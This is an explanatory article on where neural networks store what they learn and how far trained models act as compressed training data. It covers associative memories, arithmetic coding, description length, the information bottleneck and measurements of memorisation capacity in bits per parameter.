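# Neural networks as compressed training data, and where they store what they learn

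## What does it mean for a network to store something in a place?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or half a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, through long chains of multiplication and addition. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, or parameters. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets them by working through a large collection of examples and adjusting the weights until the outputs fit. After training, the weights hold what the network has learned, such as what a face looks like, which city the Space Needle is in, and sometimes the exact wording of a page.

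A network's weights take up far less space than its training examples, so training works as a kind of compression that loses most of the original data. Researchers have tried to find out how much survives and where in the network it is stored. A network has no folders or addresses, though, and people use "where" to mean three different things.

### Weights and activations

A network consists of layers of units, which many authors call neurons. For each input, every unit computes a single number, its activation. It multiplies the activations in the previous layer by the weights on its incoming connections, adds up the products, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum (a common one turns negative numbers into zero). The activations change with each input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

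Published models illustrate the difference between weights and activations. In October 2026 the French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a language model with one trillion parameters (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026). Anyone who downloads the model gets a trillion fixed numbers but no activations, which exist only while someone runs it. Weights normally stay fixed during use, though some newer systems keep adjusting them. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, counted 87 papers on the practice.

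Training starts from random weights. The network produces an output for an example, and a formula called the loss measures how far that output is from the right answer. Calculus then gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the loss. The program moves each weight a tiny step in that direction and goes on to the next examples. Hidden units, the ones between input and output, were once hard to train because the examples contain no right answer for them. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, showed how to pass the error backwards through the layers so that hidden units get a correction too. A single example therefore changes a large share of the weights slightly, and each weight accumulates changes from many examples, with no step that assigns an example to a location.

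### Three kinds of network

A convolutional image network recognises what is in a picture. Its layers slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image and record how well each patch matches the filter. Zeiler and Fergus found in 2014 that early layers of such a network detected edges, while deeper layers responded to increasingly complex patterns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, recounts this finding.

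A transformer language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For each token it carries along a list of numbers, and every layer adds to that list:

new list = old list + output of attention + output of MLP

Attention moves information between tokens, for example from "Needle" to the end of the sentence, where the model has to produce the next word. The MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, handles each token on its own. One weight matrix spreads the list over a larger set of units, a nonlinear function acts on each unit, and a second matrix turns the result back into a list of the original length. Barez and colleagues describe retrieving facts as one of the jobs that MLPs often do. The two parts also differ in how long they keep things, according to *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025): attention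 builds up a record of the current text, which the system discards afterwards, while the MLP's memory is permanent. (Attention layers have weights of their own, and those persist as well.)

Many large models run only part of their MLP weights for each token. *GC-MoE K3* (2026) describes how a routing component in the language model Kimi K3 picks 16 of 896 blocks of MLP weights to run alongside two that always run. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Mistral's Large 4 uses 49 billion of its trillion weights at a time. About 95 per cent of that model's weights are unused for a given token, but they still store the same information.

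A diffusion image generator uses a network that learns to estimate the random noise added to images during training. To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise and removes the network's estimate in many small steps, usually with a text description guiding each step.

### Three meanings of "where"

Suppose a language model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle", and someone asks where in the model this fact is. There are three things they could mean:

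1. **Where activity appears.** A researcher runs the sentence, records the activations and looks for units that respond to it. Or they train a probe, a small classifier that tries to read "Seattle" off the activations of one layer.
2. **Where an intervention changes the output.** A researcher switches off a unit, overwrites some activations or alters some weights, and checks whether "Seattle" becomes less likely.
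3. **Which weights hold the information.** These are the weights that have different values because the training text mentioned the Space Needle, and that the model uses when it recalls the fact.

The answers can differ. A transformer carries its list of numbers from layer to layer, so a probe may find "Seattle" in layer 20 because the weights of layer 5 put it there. If a researcher disables the attention layer that moves information from "Needle" to the end of the sentence, the answer disappears, though that layer may hold nothing about cities. Conversely, a part whose removal changes little may still hold the fact because, as Barez and colleagues warn, a causal analysis can identify one real pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared the second meaning with attempts to rewrite facts in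 the weights, and found that knowing which layers' restored activations brought a fact back was almost no help in choosing which layer to edit.

### Local and distributed codes

Whether something can have a place in a network depends on how the network represents it. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) describes two options. In a local code, one unit stands for one thing. In a distributed code, each thing is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many things.

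A local code is easier to read, but it uses units inefficiently. For example, suppose a network represents the position of a dot on a flat surface. With one unit for each small zone, accuracy grows only with the square root of the number of units. If the zones are large and overlap, each dot activates many units, and the combination locates the dot more precisely than any single unit could. Accuracy then grows in proportion to both the number of units and the radius of the zones. This stops working when many dots are close together, because the active units no longer show which dot activated which units.

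Real networks mix local and distributed codes. Designers of image classifiers usually impose a local code on the last layer, with one unit per category, as *Optimal localist and distributed coding of spatiotemporal spike patterns* (2018) points out. *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (2018) shows that some units deeper inside a trained network separate one class cleanly from all others. Many other units respond strongly to several things that look unrelated to people. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

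Hinton and colleagues thought distributed codes were compatible with specialised regions. They expected separate modules for, say, mental images and sentence structures, with distributed patterns inside each module, which they described as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". They also held that a pattern does not exist anywhere when it is not active. The network can re-create it because training has changed the connections, but each connection helps to store many patterns, so nobody can point to where any one of them is stored.

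### A memory made of four numbers

The smallest system with this property is the linear associative memory, described in Kohonen's *Correlation Matrix Memories* (1972) and Anderson's *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory* (1972). It stores pairs, each made up of a key, the list of numbers used as the cue, and a value, the list to be recalled. To store a pair, the memory multiplies every component of the value by every component of the key and adds the products to a matrix of weights, W. Each weight therefore changes by the product of the activity at its two ends, which Anderson thought was plausible for a synapse. To recall a value, the memory multiplies W by its key.

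Take two pairs:

- k₁ = (0.6, 0.8) with v₁ = (1, 1)
- k₂ = (0.8, −0.6) with v₂ = (1, −1)

The matrix is W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ, and its four entries come out as follows.

| Entry of W | From pair 1 | From pair 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Top right | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Bottom left | 0.6 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Bottom right | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

So W = [[1.4, 0.2], [−0.2, 1.4]]. Recall with the first key gives

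Wk₁ = (1.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8, −0.2 × 0.6 + 1.4 × 0.8) = (1, 1),

and with the second

Wk₂ = (1.4 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.6, −0.2 × 0.8 − 1.4 × 0.6) = (1, −1).

Both values come back exactly, although every entry contains a contribution from both pairs. This works because Wk₁ equals v₁ times (k₁·k₁) plus v₂ times (k₂·k₁). The first dot product is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The second is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, because the keys are at right angles, so v₂ contributes nothing to the result.

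Now set one entry to zero.

| Entry set to zero | Output for k₁, formerly (1, 1) | Output for k₂, formerly (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | (0.16, 1) | (−0.12, −1) |
| Top right | (0.84, 1) | (1.12, −1) |
| Bottom left | (1, 1.12) | (1, −0.84) |
| Bottom right | (1, −0.12) | (1, −0.16) |

Every deletion distorts both memories, and none of them removes one memory cleanly.

Suppose, though, that an experimenter sees only whether each answer is right or wrong, and counts an answer as right when the output matches the correct value better than the other value, measured by the sum of the products of their components. Three of the four deletions then appear to do no harm. The fourth, at the bottom right, makes k₁ retrieve v₂, with a score of 1.12 against 0.88 for v₁, while k₂ still retrieves the correct value. Both pairs are stored in all four entries by construction, but the experimenter would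 naturally report that pair 1 is stored in the bottom right entry and pair 2 nowhere in particular. The test has found only the entry whose deletion changes one answer from right to wrong.

Whether each memory has its own place in the matrix depends on the keys. If we replace them with a local code, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and keep the same values, the matrix becomes [[1, 1], [1, −1]], with pair 1 in the left column and pair 2 in the right. Zeroing the top left entry now spoils the first memory and leaves the second untouched. The keys are also necessary for interpreting the weights. Storing (1.4, −0.2) under the key (1, 0) and (0.2, 1.4) under (0, 1) would produce the same matrix as the original W, so its four numbers don't show which two pairs were stored.

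W also returns a value for keys that were never stored. Given (1, 0), the original W returns 0.6v₁ + 0.8v₂ = (1.4, −0.2), a blend of the stored values weighted by how closely the new key resembles each stored key. This blending is interference when the items are unrelated, but it can be useful when they are alike. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions also raises its estimate that gorillas like them. They concluded that such a memory has no sharp line between remembering and plausible reconstruction.

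Two dimensions have room for only two keys at right angles. Larger memories can hold far more keys than right angles would allow, because they can still pick out the right value despite some interference. For random keys and values of length d, Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) proved in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* that a d × d matrix can rank the correct value first for all n keys when d² exceeds about 2n log n, and that no matrix can do so below this threshold. For d = 1,000, the limit is roughly 50,000 pairs. With one unit per key, it is 1,000, according to *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024).

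Spreading storage across many connections also gives a network some tolerance of damage. A complete memory for patterns of 140 points would need 19,600 connections. Kohonen simulated one with only 4,000, placed at random, and stored two patterns in it. When he presented a key that resembled one of them, the memory returned that pattern with pieces missing.

Training a modern network does something close to storing pairs by hand. *Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) reviews a theorem by Irie and colleagues about a linear layer trained in the usual way, by small steps that reduce the error. The layer's final weights equal its starting weights plus a sum with one term for each training step, and each term is the product of the input and the error signal at that step. The inputs act as keys and the error signals as values. The layer's output therefore depends on every example it was trained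 on, but, as with the four numbers above, the terms cannot be recovered from the sum alone.

Researchers have interpreted layers of real networks as memories of this kind. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020) treats a convolutional layer of an image generator as a memory whose keys are lists of 512 numbers describing one location and whose values determine the shapes drawn there. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) treats an MLP matrix as such a memory in order to edit facts. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) finds that the weight matrices of transformers behave as such memories when the keys are nearly at right angles. It also points out that the input to a transformer's matrix is often a sum of several keys, for which a linear memory can return only the sum of their separate values. The network needs its nonlinear units to link "Space" and "Needle" together to Seattle, because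 neither word has that link alone.

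## In what sense is a trained model a compressed version of its training data?

A large language model's training text runs to tens of terabytes, while its weights are only gigabytes, as Conklin notes in *I am, myself, a lossy compression*. "Compression" is a natural word for this, but people use it in different senses. A model can be a tool for compressing files, including files it wasn't trained on. The weights can also count as a compressed file that contains the training data. And one line of research uses the word for what happens to an input's activations as it passes through the layers. It is easy to mistake evidence for compression in one sense for evidence of it in another.

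### Why predicting and compressing are the same task

A code replaces each possible message with a string of zeros and ones. Short strings are scarce, since there are only two of length 1, four of length 2 and eight of length 3. If the receiver is to know where each codeword ends, no codeword may be the beginning of another, so using "0" as a codeword rules out every longer one that starts with 0. In general, a codeword of length ℓ uses up a share 2^−ℓ of the available space, and the shares cannot add up to more than 1. Messages are shortest on average when each one's share equals its probability p. Setting 2^−ℓ = p gives the ideal length:

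ℓ = −log₂ p

A code needs probabilities, and a model that predicts the next symbol supplies them. The better the model predicts, the fewer bits the text takes.

| Probability the model gave to the symbol that came next | Cost in bits |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 |

A model's probabilities are rarely exactly right. If a symbol x turns up with probability p(x) and the model gives it probability q(x), the expected number of bits needed to encode each symbol is the sum of p(x) × −log₂ q(x) over all symbols. This is called the cross-entropy. In a town where it rains on 90 per cent of days, a forecaster who always gives rain a probability of 0.9 lets us record the weather in 0.47 bits a day on average. One who always says 0.5 needs 1 bit, and an overconfident one who always says 0.99 needs 0.68, because each dry day then takes 6.6 bits. Language models are trained to minimise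 cross-entropy, so reducing the loss also reduces the number of bits that a compressor built on the model would need.

A codeword can't be 0.15 bits long, of course. Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, solves this by turning the whole text into a single number between 0 and 1. In *Language Modeling is Compression* (2023), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues work through the string AIXI, in an alphabet of just A, I and X:

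1. The encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the letters in proportion to the model's probabilities, which are 0.45 for A, 0.3 for I and 0.25 for X. The first letter is A, so the encoder keeps the part from 0 to 0.45.
2. Given "A", the model's probabilities for the next letter are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The encoder divides the remaining interval in those proportions and keeps the part for I, from 0.09 to 0.36.
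3. The last two letters narrow the interval to between 0.322 and 0.341.
4. The encoder looks for the shortest string of bits that stands for a range inside this interval. Each bit halves the range, so 0 stands for the lower half of the original interval, 01 for the upper half of that, and so on. The string 0101010 stands for 0.328125 to 0.3359375, which fits.

The interval's width equals the model's probability for the text so far (0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27 after two letters). The final width of 0.019 corresponds to 5.7 bits. The code takes 7 bits, compared with 32 for four letters in an ordinary text file. Rounding adds less than two bits to the whole text, however long it is, so in a long text each symbol takes almost exactly −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave it. To decode the number, the receiver makes the same first division, sees that the number lies in A's part, writes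 down A, and repeats the process for the next letter. The receiver needs an identical copy of the model to do this.

A compressor can also be used to predict text. If adding a letter to a text makes the output of gzip, a common compression program, 3 bits longer, then gzip in effect gives that letter a probability of 2⁻³, or one in eight. When Delétang and colleagues used gzip this way to continue a Wikipedia article about the House of Lords, it produced gibberish, whereas the language model Chinchilla produced plausible sentences about peers.

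### A model as a compressor

Delétang and colleagues then tested how well existing language models compressed different kinds of data. They took a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale patches of photographs and recorded English speech, cut the data into pieces of 2,048 bytes, and fed the models' predictions into an arithmetic coder. Although Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, had trained mainly on text, it reduced the image patches to 43.4 per cent of their raw size and the speech to 16.4 per cent, according to the paper's abstract. The paper's table of results gives 48.0 and 21.0 per cent. Both sets of figures are better than those for PNG, an image format, which reduced the patches to 58.5 per cent, and FLAC, an audio format, which reduced the speech to 30.3 per cent.

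Chinchilla's training text probably did not contain these photographs or recordings in any form, so the result is little evidence of what its weights had stored. The model's predictions improved as it processed each piece because it could use regularities in earlier bytes to predict later ones. Small transformers trained only on Wikipedia could not do this. One with 3.2 million parameters compressed Wikipedia well but more than doubled the size of the images and the speech, because encoding a byte takes more bits after a confident wrong prediction than with no prediction.

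For the Wikipedia text, Delétang and colleagues also calculated what happens when the compressed file has to include the model.

| Compressor | Size without the weights | Size with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 8.9% | 1,408.9% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3% | 14,008.3% |

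Llama 2's weights take 2 bytes each, which makes 14 gigabytes, or fourteen times the size of the file they are supposed to compress.

Whether the weights should count depends on the question. Two people who both have Llama 2 can exchange Wikipedia at 8.9 per cent of its size, just as two people with the same dictionary can exchange page and line numbers instead of words. The compressed Wikipedia is then the 89 megabytes of arithmetic code, and the model is the tool for reading it. If the model is the compressed file, its weights count in full, and for one gigabyte Llama 2 does far worse than gzip. The weights matter less with more data, and if the rates in the table held, Llama 2 would match gzip at about 60 gigabytes of text. Delétang and colleagues conclude that every dataset has a best model size, and that the largest models are only worth using on terabytes of data.

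### How to count what the weights hold

Llama 2's weights occupy 14 gigabytes, but training may have put much less information into them. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) compares ways of counting that information for image classifiers. Suppose Alice has 60,000 labeled pictures of handwritten digits (the standard MNIST dataset) and Bob has only the pictures. Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. Without a model, each label takes log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, for a total of 199,000 bits.

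With a **two-part code**, Alice trains a network, sends Bob the weights, and then sends the labels, coded with the network's predictions:

total = bits for the weights + sum of −log₂ p(label)

This is the calculation behind the last column of the table above, and the result is just as poor here. At 32 bits per weight, the weights alone take up more than 8.6 million bits. Even versions of the network that engineers had shrunk for small devices take up more than 400,000 bits.

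With a **prequential code**, Alice never sends the weights at all:

1. Alice and Bob agree on a network design, a training procedure and a random seed.
2. Alice sends the first few labels at full price.
3. Both of them train the network on those labels and end up with identical weights.
4. Alice sends the next batch of labels, coded with this network's predictions. Bob decodes them, both retrain on everything sent so far, and they repeat this until Bob has all the labels.

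Bob can then train the final network himself. The total code length is the sum of the losses on each batch, measured before the network has trained on that batch.

| Thousands of bits for the labels | MNIST | CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 199 | 166 |
| Two-part code, 32 bits per weight | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Prequential code | 4.1 | 45.3 |

Once Bob has the final network, encoding the labels would take very few bits. Blier and Ollivier subtract this number from the prequential total and interpret the difference as the amount of information the weights contain about the labels. On MNIST, the difference can be at most 4,100 bits, although networks for this task occupy millions of bits on disk.

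Random labels make this figure easier to interpret. Ordinary training can get a network to reproduce labels assigned to the pictures at random. No code can shorten such labels, because the earlier ones don't help predict the later ones, so the prequential code takes the full 199,000 bits. If the final network reproduces every label, then by the subtraction its weights hold nearly all of those bits. With the true labels, the network needs at most a fiftieth as many, because most labels follow from a pattern it learned from the others.

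Bob already has the pictures, so the figures don't measure how much of any picture the weights retain. The figures can also be too high, because large networks predict badly when they have seen little data. On CIFAR-10, one large network needed 5,000 examples before its running total fell below the total without a model.

For a language model, the text is both the input and the thing to predict, so the same subtraction applies to the training data itself. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) estimates a model's description length this way from the record of an ordinary training run. The estimate is roughly the area between the training loss curve and its final level. The paper describes this as useful but not rigorous. One reason for caution is that a prequential code encodes only data, not weights, so it isn't obvious that the difference measures anything about the weights. *Does Compression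 Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this problem. It proves that when a network ends up fitting its training labels almost perfectly, the expected difference is at least as large as the number of bits needed to describe the trained weights to someone who already has the inputs and the training procedure. This puts an upper limit on the total information in the weights, but it doesn't show which weights hold that information or how much each one can hold.

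### Deciding what to lose

All of these codes are lossless, since Bob recovers every label. Someone who downloads only the weights of a language model has just the first part of a two-part code. They lack the second part, which would correct the model's predictions wherever they differ from the real text. They can recover some passages exactly and others only approximately, so the weights alone are a lossy compression of the training data.

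Lossy compression needs a rule for what to throw away. Rate-distortion theory describes the choice as a trade-off between the rate (the number of bits kept) and the distortion (the resulting error). The JPEG format for photographs discards colour variations that the human eye hardly notices. Conklin argues that a language model's rule comes from next-token prediction, so a detail is worth keeping if it helps to predict what comes next.

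The information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed around 2000, turns this into a formula. Let X be the input, Y the thing to predict, and Z some representation of the input. The mutual information I(X;Z) is the number of bits that knowing Z reveals about X, on average. The best representation is the one that minimises

I(X;Z) − β I(Y;Z),

where β sets how much a bit about the target is worth. Suppose X is one of eight equally likely pictures, four of cats and four of dogs, with two of each taken indoors, and Y is the animal. With β = 2, four possible representations compare as follows.

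| What Z records | I(X;Z) | I(Y;Z) | Value of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of the eight pictures it is | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Cat or dog | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Indoors or outdoors | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Cat or dog" is the best choice because it keeps the one useful bit and drops the other two. With β = 0.5, the penalty for recording the useful bit would outweigh its benefit, so it would be best to record nothing.

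When researchers apply this to a neural network, Z stands for the activations of a layer. Yang and colleagues point out that the bottleneck therefore measures compression in the representations, while description length measures it in the parameters. A network can have compressed activations without having compressed weights. For example, if its weights contained a lookup table of every training picture and its label, its activations could carry only the label, and would count as very well compressed, while the weights held the entire training set. Yang and colleagues cite an example of this kind by Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues. The two measures are still linked in one direction. A proper account of what the activations reveal about a training set needs an extra term for how much the network itself depends on that set, and Yang and colleagues show that this term can't exceed the description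 length of the weights.

### Do activations become more compressed during training?

In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) reported that training has two phases. They trained small networks to sort 4,096 patterns of twelve binary inputs into two classes. To measure mutual information, they divided the range of each unit's activation into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin the activation fell into. In the first few hundred passes through the data, the layers gained information about the label. Over the following thousands of passes, they lost information about the input. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby thought that random fluctuations in training drove this second phase, and that this phase was largely why deep networks can avoid overfitting.

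Their networks used an activation function called tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, repeated the experiment and got the same result with tanh, but found no compression phase with ReLU, a more common function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. They attribute the difference to the bins used to measure the information. These networks add no noise, so the exact activations generally identify the input completely, and for continuous inputs the mutual information is infinite. The measured values are finite only because the activations are grouped into bins. As the weights of a tanh network grow during training, more activations end up close to −1 or 1 and fall into the two outermost bins, so the measured information for a single unit drops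 towards 1 bit. ReLU has no upper limit, so its positive activations keep spreading out.

Saxe and colleagues found the same compression when they trained on the whole dataset at every step, which removes the random fluctuations. Some networks compressed but generalised badly, and others generalised well without compressing. When they added inputs irrelevant to the task, information about those inputs did fall, but while the network was learning the task, not in a later phase.

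Later work has not fully settled the matter. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that Gabrié and colleagues did find compression with ReLU, on a task that mixed relevant and irrelevant information. In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) avoided the problem of infinite values by training 375 networks whose measured units could only be on or off. Most of these networks lost at least a quarter of their peak information about the input by the end of training. In one that classified handwritten digits, the activations had mostly collapsed into ten patterns, as many as there are digits. But more compressed networks did not consistently perform better on new data. The method also works only for very narrow layers. With 10,000 test images, the estimates are reliable for up to about ten units, and many earlier studies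 had measured layers too wide for their data to give reliable estimates.

*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) studies this question in large language models. The researchers used OLMo2, a family of models whose developers released copies of the weights from many points during training. They ran 10,000 samples of web text through each copy and recorded the activations at every layer. Sorting thousands of units into bins would have taken too much memory, so they used a method called soft entropy. It scales each token's list of activations to length 1, which makes it a point on the surface of a sphere, and then divides the token among 100 random points on that sphere, with the nearest points getting the largest shares. Entropy is high when the activations point in all directions, because the total is then spread evenly over the 100 points, and low when they cluster.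 The information about a token such as "cat" is the entropy of all activations minus the entropy of those that belong to "cat".

They also needed labels for the input and the output. Whole contexts almost never repeat, so they labeled each input with its current token or its last two, three or four tokens, and each output with the same number of tokens from the following text.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, information about the output rose first. Then, around when the loss began to flatten, information about the input started to fall. With the longer labels, information about the output fell as well, so the second phase removed more than irrelevant detail. The 32-billion-parameter model followed a similar path, but the 1-billion-parameter model failed to compress. Size alone can't explain this, because in Pythia, an older family, the 1.4-billion-parameter model compressed while the 6.9-billion-parameter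 model was still expanding when training ended. Conklin and colleagues suggest that the larger Pythia model had not trained on enough text.

They then compared 47 finished models on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following.

| Measure, from activations | Rank correlation with average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Information about the input | −0.38 |
| Information about the output | 0.08 (not significant) |
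| Output information divided by input information | 0.52 |
| Information about which of two answers people preferred | 0.76 |

The ratio in the third row is their measure of how well a model compresses. It predicted scores on mathematics and factual questions but not on instruction following. The last row suggests that which information a model keeps matters more than how compactly it stores it. However, the preference data often favoured the more correct answer, so a link with test scores is not very surprising.

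Soft entropy is a smoother form of binning, so its values also depend on a resolution that the researchers chose, as Saxe and colleagues pointed out about binning. Halving the number of reference points changed the values but not the two-phase pattern, which is somewhat reassuring. The method also measures only the direction of each activation vector and ignores its length. Conklin and colleagues could not compute the theoretical limit for vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens, so they used a straight line on which every bit of information about the input is also a bit about the output. The true limit may be lower, in which case some models are closer to it than they appear.

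If all these figures are right, they show that training changes what a model's activations keep and drop from whatever text it is processing, and that this has some relation to performance. They don't measure how much of the training data remains in the weights.

### Is a language model like a JPEG?

The writer Ted Chiang's comparison of language models to JPEG, a form of lossy compression, has drawn both agreement and objections. Cho, in *Are JPEG and LM similar to each other?*, defends it when applied to whole collections of images or texts instead of single items. JPEG turns many slightly different photographs into the same output, so the collection of possible outputs is less varied than the collection of originals and takes fewer bits to describe. Training a language model likewise replaces the distribution of human text with a simpler one that resembles it. In both cases, the copy can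 lose things that were in the original and make things likely that were not.

The second kind of error is a defect in a JPEG, because it adds something the camera never recorded. Cho argues that in a language model it is how generalisation happens. The model gives a high probability to sentences that nobody has written, and many of them are good. Invented facts arise in the same way. Unlike a JPEG, which is always a damaged version of one particular photograph, a paragraph from a language model need not be a damaged version of any paragraph in its training data.

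A language model also differs from a collection of JPEGs because it has no separate file for each training example. Each JPEG holds one photograph, and its owner can open, copy or delete it without affecting the others. One small program decodes every picture. A language model has a single set of weights for the entire collection, and those weights are both the file and the decoder. As in the memory made of four numbers, each weight combines contributions from many examples. To get a passage out, a user has to supply a prompt that leads to it, and the weights contain no list of prompts that would work.

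JPEG also compresses each photograph independently, applying the same rule to all of them at a given quality setting, whereas what a language model loses from a page depends on the rest of its training data. If other pages already make a sentence easy to predict, the sentence needs few additional bits, and the model may reproduce it exactly without storing much that is specific to that page. To reproduce an unpredictable string, such as a telephone number, the model has to store bits specific to that string.

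## How much of its training data does a model keep?

A fixed set of weights has room for only so many bits, and simple counting gives an upper limit. If each of W weights takes up b bits, the weights have at most 2^(bW) different settings. Suppose a network has to be able to learn any set of n facts, each with one of m possible answers. There are mⁿ such sets, and each needs its own setting, so

bW ≥ n log₂ m,

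as *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) shows for networks that store facts. Ten weights of 16 bits each have 160 bits between them. If every fact has 1,024 possible answers and so takes 10 bits, they can hold 16 facts at most.

A model's capacity is the largest number of bits about its training data that it can hold. Most measurements put this between 2 and 4 bits per parameter, well below the 16 or 32 bits that each parameter usually takes up.

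### Separating memorisation from generalisation

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) distinguish unintended memorisation, which is information a model keeps about a particular training text, from generalisation. They give the example of a text that asks for 2¹⁰⁰ and supplies the 31-digit answer. A model that later produces the answer may have memorised the text, which would be unintended memorisation, or it may have learned to multiply, which would be generalisation.

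They measure it in code length, comparing the trained model with a reference model, which stands for the general patterns in the data:

memorisation of a text = bits needed with the reference model − bits needed with whichever of the two models does better on that text

If the reference model needs 100 bits to encode a sentence and the trained model needs 70, the trained model has memorised 30 bits of the sentence. If both need 5 bits to encode the answer to a sum, the trained model has memorised none of the answer, however reliably it gets the sum right.

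The result depends on the choice of reference. With a reference model that had learned very little English, ordinary grammar would count as memorisation.

### Training on random text

Morris and colleagues first got around this problem by using text without patterns. They made sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. A token then takes log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits to encode, and a sequence takes 704. As with randomly assigned labels, any bits the model saves on the training sequences must come from having memorized them.

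The researchers trained networks of the GPT-2 design, with roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters, for a million steps each on datasets of different sizes. The networks memorised small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the total number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off. One network with 6.86 million parameters reached 25.1 million bits, which is the information in about 35,700 of the sequences, or 3.65 bits per parameter. Other networks reached between 2.9 and 3.9 bits per parameter, with an average of 3.51, and the paper's headline figure is 3.6.

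These networks had 16-bit weights. When Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with 32-bit weights, the average capacity rose only 9 per cent, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so the extra 16 bits in each weight mostly do not store training data.

All of these figures are lower bounds, because other values of the same weights might hold more than the ones training found. On the largest datasets, the networks ended up below the plateau, but Morris and colleagues expected them to approach it with more passes through the data.

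### What changes with real text

On real text, a network can lower its loss by memorising or by learning patterns that many texts share. Morris and colleagues trained networks on 64-token pieces of web text with all duplicates removed, and used larger or more widely trained models as the reference.

The networks memorised less about each example as the dataset grew, partly because their limited capacity was divided among more examples. If the 6.86-million-parameter network can hold 25.1 million bits, it can hold on average 251 bits about each of 100,000 examples, but only 25 about each of a million. Total memorisation, measured against the strongest reference model, rose while the dataset was small and then declined as the networks began to learn general patterns in place of details.

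The loss on new text rose as the size of the dataset, in bits, approached the network's capacity, then fell rapidly once the dataset exceeded it. This rise and fall in error on unseen examples is known as double descent. Morris and colleagues suggest that a network which can no longer store examples one by one has to share information between them, and that this sharing produces generalisation.

Networks can also generalise without running out of capacity. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. Some networks generalised straight away, even though their estimated capacities were well above what they needed to memorise every training example. Song and Ye timed how long networks of each size took to learn the rule and to memorise an equal amount of random data. The smaller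 networks learned the rule faster than they memorised the random data. Larger networks memorised faster, and they fitted the training examples before they got new ones right. So when a network generalises depends on how quickly it learns the rule and how quickly it memorises, as well as on its capacity, at least for very small networks and a task with an exact rule.

Two more results from the web-text experiments affect how to interpret studies of extraction, in which researchers try to get a model to output its training data. Networks trained on very little data could complete every training passage exactly when given its first 32 tokens. As the dataset grew, the success rate fell until it was almost the same as for passages the network had never seen. That rate was still above zero, so the remaining completions were good guesses. A network can also hold information about a passage without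 being able to reproduce it. In some cases, Morris and colleagues could extract none of the passages but could still tell from the loss alone whether a passage had been in the training data, with a score of 0.97 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5.

### Two bits per parameter for facts

Random strings give the purest measure of storage, but people mostly want facts from a language model. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of invented people. They chose each person's details at random, so they could calculate exactly how much information each biography contained.

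| Detail | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| City of birth | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Main subject | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| City of work | follows from the employer | 0 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |

The facts in each person's biography amount to about 48 bits, plus a few for the name. The wording of the sentences does not add to this count. Allen-Zhu and Li used a model's performance on the biographies to calculate the minimum number of bits it must store.

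After seeing each fact 1,000 times, in whatever wording, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, whether they were shallow or deep, small or large. After 100 times, they stored only 1 bit per parameter, so rarer facts take more parameters to store. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined.

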